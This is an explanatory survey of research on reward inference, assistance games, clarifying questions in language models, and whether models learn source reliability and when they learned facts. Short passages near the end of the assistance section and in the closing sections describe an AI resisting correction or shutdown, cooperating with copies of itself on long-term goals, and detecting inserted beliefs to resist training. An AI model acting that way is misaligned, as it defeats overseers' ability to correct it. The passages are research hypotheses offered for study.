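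| Bayes' rule with Gaussian noise | keeps the flour | makes no cake |
| MIRD | makes dough | makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | keeps the flour | makes cake |

Making dough is right if one of the inputs is correct, because Alice then wants cake or toast, and dough keeps both possible. If the high weights on cake and toast are both errors, she wants pasta, and making dough uses up the flour needed for it. Neither input favors pasta, which MIRD treats as evidence about what she wants, while MIRD-IF allows that it may be a coincidence. None of the seven methods satisfies the strong version of the third requirement and also allows for separate errors in each weight.

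The Gaussian method fails the easier test because its standard deviation is the same whether or not the inputs agree. Its estimate for cake has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it gives a probability of about 22% that Alice dislikes cake.

In another test, toast had a weight of 1 and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the weights always led to toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger weight overrode the smaller one least often, but the robot sometimes did nothing. If every run in a sample happens to show toast, the inferred reward can give dough a negative weight.

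These are qualitative results from one toy kitchen with known dynamics, and each MIRD sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test the requirement about intermediate trade-offs. That requirement is mainly useful for deciding what to ask a person, and the robot in their kitchen can pause at the dough but has no person to ask.

### Learning while acting

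In the assistance framework, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter that only the person knows. The assistant chooses its actions based on the history of what both have done, and a good assistant maximises the total shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of this framework in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

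*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020), which Krasheninnikov co-wrote with nine others, compares assistance with the more common approach of first learning a reward and then training a policy to maximise it. In assistance, a single policy both learns about the reward and acts to maximise it. Asking the person a question is one of the actions available to the assistant, so it can weigh how useful the answer would be.

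In the flight example, suppose the assistant thinks the rewards (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) are equally likely. If it has to book at once, the two-dollar flight is the best choice, with an expected score of (−47 − 23)/2 = −35. If it asks first, it can book the right flight and score −18 in either case. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 17 points, and the assistant should ask whenever the penalty for asking is smaller than that. The average reward (−5, −5) also gives the two-dollar flight −35, so averaging is fine for an assistant that must act immediately. But an assistant that keeps only the average can no longer tell that asking would help.

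*Assistance with large language models* (Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, 2022) highlights two behaviours from the 2020 paper. Assistants ask only about preferences that matter for the current task, and they try to preserve option value. In the flight example, asking about wall paint is useless because no answer would change the booking. If Alice is asleep and the fares hold until morning, the assistant should wait.

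Shah and colleagues also showed that, once the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard kind of decision problem in which part of the state (here $\theta$) is hidden. Existing solvers therefore apply, but they work poorly on large problems, and the early demonstrations used toy gridworlds.

The framework assumes that people know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* and studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like by trying things. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how the person behaves. With a wrong model, it can become confident in a wrong reward, like the robot that multiplied two bad likelihoods. It then expects to learn nothing by asking and has no reason to let anyone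 correct it or switch it off.

### A language model that asks questions

In 2022, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger tried to apply assistance to language models. They used AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs vague questions with the clear questions a person might have meant. For each of 611 vague questions, human labellers wrote a clarifying question and replies to it, one for each possible meaning. The researchers named the resulting 1,771 dialogues ClarifyingQA.

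They fine-tuned GPT-3, then a leading language model, to imitate the assistant in these dialogues and to answer 12,311 other clear questions directly. The model had to decide whether to answer or ask. The baseline was a copy of GPT-3 that always answered directly. Scores are the fraction of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.244 |
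| Assistance model | 0.161 | 0.242 |
| Assistance model, forced to answer | 0.134 | 0.244 |
| Assistance model, forced to ask | 0.166 | 0.205 |
| Assistance model, balanced training data | 0.131 | 0.167 |

Asking for clarification helped a little on vague questions and barely hurt on clear ones. The forced-answer row shows that the gain came from asking, since the same model did worse when it could not ask. Even with clarification, accuracy on vague questions stayed far below accuracy on clear ones.

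One reason is that the model failed to ask a clarifying question in 44.6% of the cases where it should have. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed this to the small share of clarifying questions in the training data. When they cut the number of direct answers to 611, to match the number of clarifying questions, the model failed to ask in only 7.1% of those cases, but its rate of unnecessary questions rose from 1.2% to 12.2%. Its accuracy also fell, probably because it had seen far fewer answers. They point out that developers of a real product would not necessarily know the right balance between questions and answers.

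Another weakness was the simulated user, a second copy of GPT-3 that replied to the assistant's clarifying questions. The researchers suspect that its replies were poor, because the assistant's score fell when it was forced to ask for clarification of questions that were already clear. The simulated user was also given the question it was supposed to have in mind, so a helpful reply may have depended little on how well the assistant asked.

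### Does a trained network reason like an assistant?

The GPT-3 model learned when to ask questions by imitating people. It never calculated how useful an answer would be, and how readily it asked changed with the mix of training examples. This points to a general objection to assistance as a route to safe AI. Deep learning searches for a program that performs well on the training data, and many different programs do. One may keep track of what the person could want and ask when it is unsure, while another may have learned that certain phrases usually precede a question. The two behave alike in training but can differ in new situations, and developers don't know how to make sure they get the one that tracks what the person could want.

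A related complaint is that assistance was too hard to use. Lawrence Chan, who was first author of the bandit paper and co-authored the 2020 paper with Krasheninnikov, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that such formalisms "never really saw much traction". By 2022, AI developers had settled on the cruder approach of training a reward model on human preferences and optimising a network against it.

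*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made progress on both problems. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant earns a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because almost every block it placed early in training was wrong.

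AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location in the finished house, and another predicts the player's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. A simulated player working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 block actions. When AssistanceZero helped, the two together completed 79.8%, and the player took 158 actions.

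Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. If the assistant had built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. *AssistanceZero* does not compare this assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to this game.

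Training a network to predict the goal partly answers the objection, because developers can inspect the prediction. However, the assistant performed just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the finished policy can act without explicit planning. The experiment does not show whether the policy weighs the player's possible goals in unfamiliar situations. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues only outline a plan, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

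Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask what an assistant can be sure of learning. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The researchers measure the pair's assistance regret,

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}),$$

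which compares what they earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They give efficient algorithms for which this regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ when $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. In the long run, the pair is therefore sure to earn on average at least 63% of the best possible reward. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, RP and NP, are the same.

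The proof treats the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each made up of an action by the person and the assistant's response. Adding a pair helps less when the set is already large, and known algorithms handle problems with such diminishing returns. The person and the assistant must also coordinate, so the person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt.

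The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, so a pair may do much better in practice. But it applies only if the person also follows the prescribed algorithm and the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A chatbot usually sees no such reward, and its users don't follow an algorithm.

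## Do language models learn which sources to trust, and do they encode when they learned something?

The kitchen robot in Krasheninnikov's MIRD experiments could not tell which of its two sources was wrong. Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because their training text mixes encyclopedia articles with jokes, rumours and conspiracy theories. People learn to trust Wikipedia more than the message board 4chan. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn to make similar distinctions from ordinary training. They found that it can, at least on small artificial datasets.

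### In-context and out-of-context learning

Suppose a prompt states that xyz is another name for Cleopatra and then asks when xyz was born. A model that uses the statement to answer is learning in context. In out-of-context learning, the prompt contains only the question, and the model saw the statement about xyz in a separate document during training. The researchers say that a model internalizes a statement to the extent that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone in London to travel to Rome to see the tower.

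Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and engineers usually design a special training procedure for it. Here, ordinary fine-tuning changed how much the model learned from later documents. The researchers first called this effect "out-of-context meta-learning", in *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023). Later that year they changed the name to "meta-out-of-context learning", in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). In a July 2024 blog post, Krasheninnikov recalls that many people found the terms confusing, and that NeurIPS rejected the paper although every reviewer had voted to accept it. The 2024 version therefore calls the effect "implicit meta-learning".

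### Two stages of training

The main dataset covers 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced each name with a random alias. They also replaced exact dates with decades or centuries, because an exact birthday would identify the person. A definition is a line made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags are random strings, so they start out with no meaning for the model.

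In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and question-answer pairs, each a separate document. Suppose "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "plokij" the unreliable one. If two of the definitions are "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and "plokij abc Socrates", the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra, but the answers about abc fit someone other than Socrates, perhaps a person who lived in the UK.

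In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "plokij qwe Curie". Both definitions are true, meaning that the researchers later scored answers against Darwin and Curie. But the training data had no questions about bgn or qwe, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked the model about the aliases and counted the answers that exactly matched a correct one. They ran the experiment 20 times, with new aliases, new tags and a new grouping of the people each time. After the first stage, the model did best on new questions about aliases with true definitions. It did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had internalized the false definitions to some extent, even though they contradicted its training questions.

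The main result is that, in the second stage, the model answered questions about aliases like bgn more accurately than those about aliases like qwe. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the gap does not come from memorising one kind better. The gap was larger for questions such as "What is the name of bgn?", which never appeared in training. This suggests that the model had linked the alias to the person, and had not merely become better at familiar questions.

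For comparison, the researchers also placed each definition directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, even for aliases it had never seen in training. This is in-context learning, because the tag is in the prompt when the model answers. In the main experiment, the prompt contains neither tag nor definition, so the tag can only have influenced the answers through its effect on training.

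The 2024 version includes a control result that remains unexplained, involving a third tag that first appears in the second stage. According to the paper's description, the model seems to have internalized definitions with this new tag even more than those with the reliable tag, but the order reversed when the model was trained on all the data at once. If the two-stage result is right, the first stage may mainly have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag.

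### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

In the main experiment, the tag always matched the truth of the definitions in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often it matched. When the tags were right only half the time, and therefore useless, the model internalized true definitions more than false ones regardless of the tag. The tags had more effect as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model internalized false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag, although its training questions showed which definitions were true.

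The effect also depends on word order. On questions about a person's name, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The test questions give the alias and ask about the person, so a model that has only learned to go from the person to the alias cannot answer them.

The effect tended to be stronger in larger models. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder dataset about books, films and other creative works, however, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors also count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as a replication, but its detailed results are less convincing. Its accuracy fell during training in one experiment, and another showed no visible effect.

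The effect was stronger when each training update used a smaller batch of documents. It almost disappeared with batches of about 16,000 documents, which is nearly the whole dataset. However, the model also did worse on every kind of question, so large batches may have weakened the effect simply by weakening learning in general.

Two further experiments show that the effect does not depend on a pretrained language model. In one, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on aliases for numbers from 0 to 99. The questions asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight numbers. The effect was weak but highly statistically significant across 50 runs. When the researchers gave the network more questions per alias, it could reach 99% accuracy from the questions alone, and the definitions stopped making a difference.

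The other experiment used an image-recognition network. The aliases were 3 × 3 grids of handwritten digits, each standing for a grid of labels, and the tags were patterns of black and white squares along the top of the image. The network again learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, as long as there were at least about 50 aliases, and the effect was larger with more aliases.

### Two possible mechanisms

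Krasheninnikov and his co-authors propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first is gradient alignment. A gradient shows how to change a network's parameters to raise its error on a given example fastest, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on a definition, its error $L$ on a related question changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{question}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{definition}}.$$

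When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. The hypothesis is that the first stage aligns these gradients more for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, and that this difference carries over to new aliases.

The researchers checked this with a model that had completed only the first stage, so it had not yet seen the new aliases. For these aliases, the gradients of definitions and questions were indeed more similar in direction when the definition had the reliable tag.

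The cause of the alignment is less clear. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors suspect a known tendency of small-batch training to favour parameters for which the gradients of different examples vary little. The batch-size experiment fits this explanation. But measured by squared distance, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were no closer to those of their questions than the gradients of the other definitions were, and possibly further away. The researchers attribute this to the larger gradients of the definitions with the reliable tag.

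The second explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to look up only the reliable ones when it answers a question. If so, its activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing a text, might reveal which tag an alias had. The researchers tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations. For definitions in the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not predict which tag an alias had, or even whether it had a definition.

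The probes succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name, so the method can find this information when it is present. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is absent, but Krasheninnikov concludes in his post that the selective retrieval hypothesis is "wrong / incomplete as stated". In a revised version of the hypothesis, the model always retrieves from where reliable definitions are stored, and gets noise if nothing is there. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors find this plausible, but it does not explain why the probes could not detect the noise.

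A simpler reading is that the model learned to treat the tags as words for "is" and "isn't". The authors find this interpretation useful but don't consider it an explanation, because nothing in the training data rewarded the model for applying those meanings to aliases without questions. They also tried the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, with only the second stage of training. This reproduced only part of the effect, because the model internalized the "is" statements better when tested on names but not when tested on facts such as the person's country.

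### From random tags to real sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues name three main limitations: they have no conclusive explanation for their results, they do not formally define internalization, and they used only toy datasets. They think that teaching models which sources are reliable could help against misinformation and bias. But the same mechanism could help a false belief spread if many training documents support it and so make it look consistent.

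They also worry that a model could internalize true information about its own training and evaluation, and suggest that developers might remove some of it from the training data. A more speculative concern involves functional decision theory, under which an agent cooperates with other agents that reason as it does. A model that internalized this theory from its training text might cooperate with future copies of itself, and so pursue long-term goals even though its training only rewards predicting the next word.

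Developers can tag real documents with their source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on average across ten benchmarks as a standard model trained on 50% more data.

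The model's accuracy also varied with the domain name in the prompt. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly after the domain name of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% after that of 4chan, and 54.7% without a domain name.

This shows that a model can learn what to expect from a source, but the domain name is in the prompt when the model answers, as in the in-context version of Krasheninnikov's experiment. To test implicit meta-learning, researchers would train a model on different claims from two sources, then ask it about those claims without naming either source. Gao and colleagues also tried scrambled domain names, which show only which documents share a source, and concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

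Source information can also do harm. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that adding it made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short excerpt. Without it, models have to recognise sources mainly by style. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, gives this reliance on style as one reason models have difficulty with its fairly simple task. The cues in ordinary training text may therefore be much weaker than a tag that is always right.

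### Does a model encode when it learned something?

A model could also encode when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six datasets in succession. The data again consisted of questions and answers about famous people under aliases, this time with 16,000 people and no definitions. Each alias appeared in only one dataset.

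The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as "What does xyz mean?", and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each training stage, which gave six points. The points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane.

One axis of this plane was the average difference between the first and last stages, which separates those two points by construction but does not guarantee the order of the four in between. The researchers computed the axis from two training runs, and the points from two other runs with different aliases also fell in the right order along it. Even an axis based only on stages five and six put all six points in order. Because the lines from separate runs were roughly parallel, the researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

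The averages can be in order even if the activations for individual aliases overlap. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to tell the stages apart and tested them on aliases left out of the probes' training data. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in every row of the table.

| What the researchers tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First or last stage, random aliases | over 90% |
| The same, after 30 epochs of mixed data | about 63% |
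| First or last stage, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | about 80% |
| The same, after 30 epochs of mixed data | about 60% |
| First or last stage, Llama-3.1-8B with a cheaper form of fine-tuning | about 85% |
| Model trained to report which of two stages an alias came from | 79.8% |

To test whether the direction reflects the first or the latest encounter, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the six datasets again. That dataset's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the latest encounter matters more. The order of some other stages sometimes reversed too. Training on a stage for 15 epochs (passes through the data) instead of five also pushed its average further towards the recent end.

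The mixed-data test complicates this interpretation. The researchers shuffled all six datasets and trained the model on the mixture for another 30 epochs, after which every alias was equally recent. The probes still did better than chance, and their accuracy hardly fell after the first few epochs. The researchers suggest that the distinction persists because it does no harm, so training doesn't push the model to erase it, but they leave open exactly what the direction measures.

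The researchers tested whether the signal arises because the model is more confident about recent material, or because recent material produces larger activations. In a simpler two-stage experiment, they selected examples so that the two stages matched on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output. At most positions in the text, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on the same number of random ones. But matching on the uncertainty and variety of the text the model then generated lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence may therefore explain part of the signal, but not most of it.

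The researchers fine-tuned a two-stage model to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" Its 79.8% accuracy on aliases left out of this fine-tuning, listed in the table, shows that the model itself can use the information.

The paper connects this ability to attempts to change what models believe. Developers can insert a belief by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that all support it. If they insert several false beliefs at the same time and the model discovers that one is false, it might identify the others because it learned them at the same time. A model might also notice during training what the latest updates were pushing it towards, and resist. These are hypotheses, since the experiments do not show a model using the signal without being trained to report it. The paper suggests that if models can find inserted beliefs this way, developers could look for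 ways to make a new belief seem as if the model learned it earlier.
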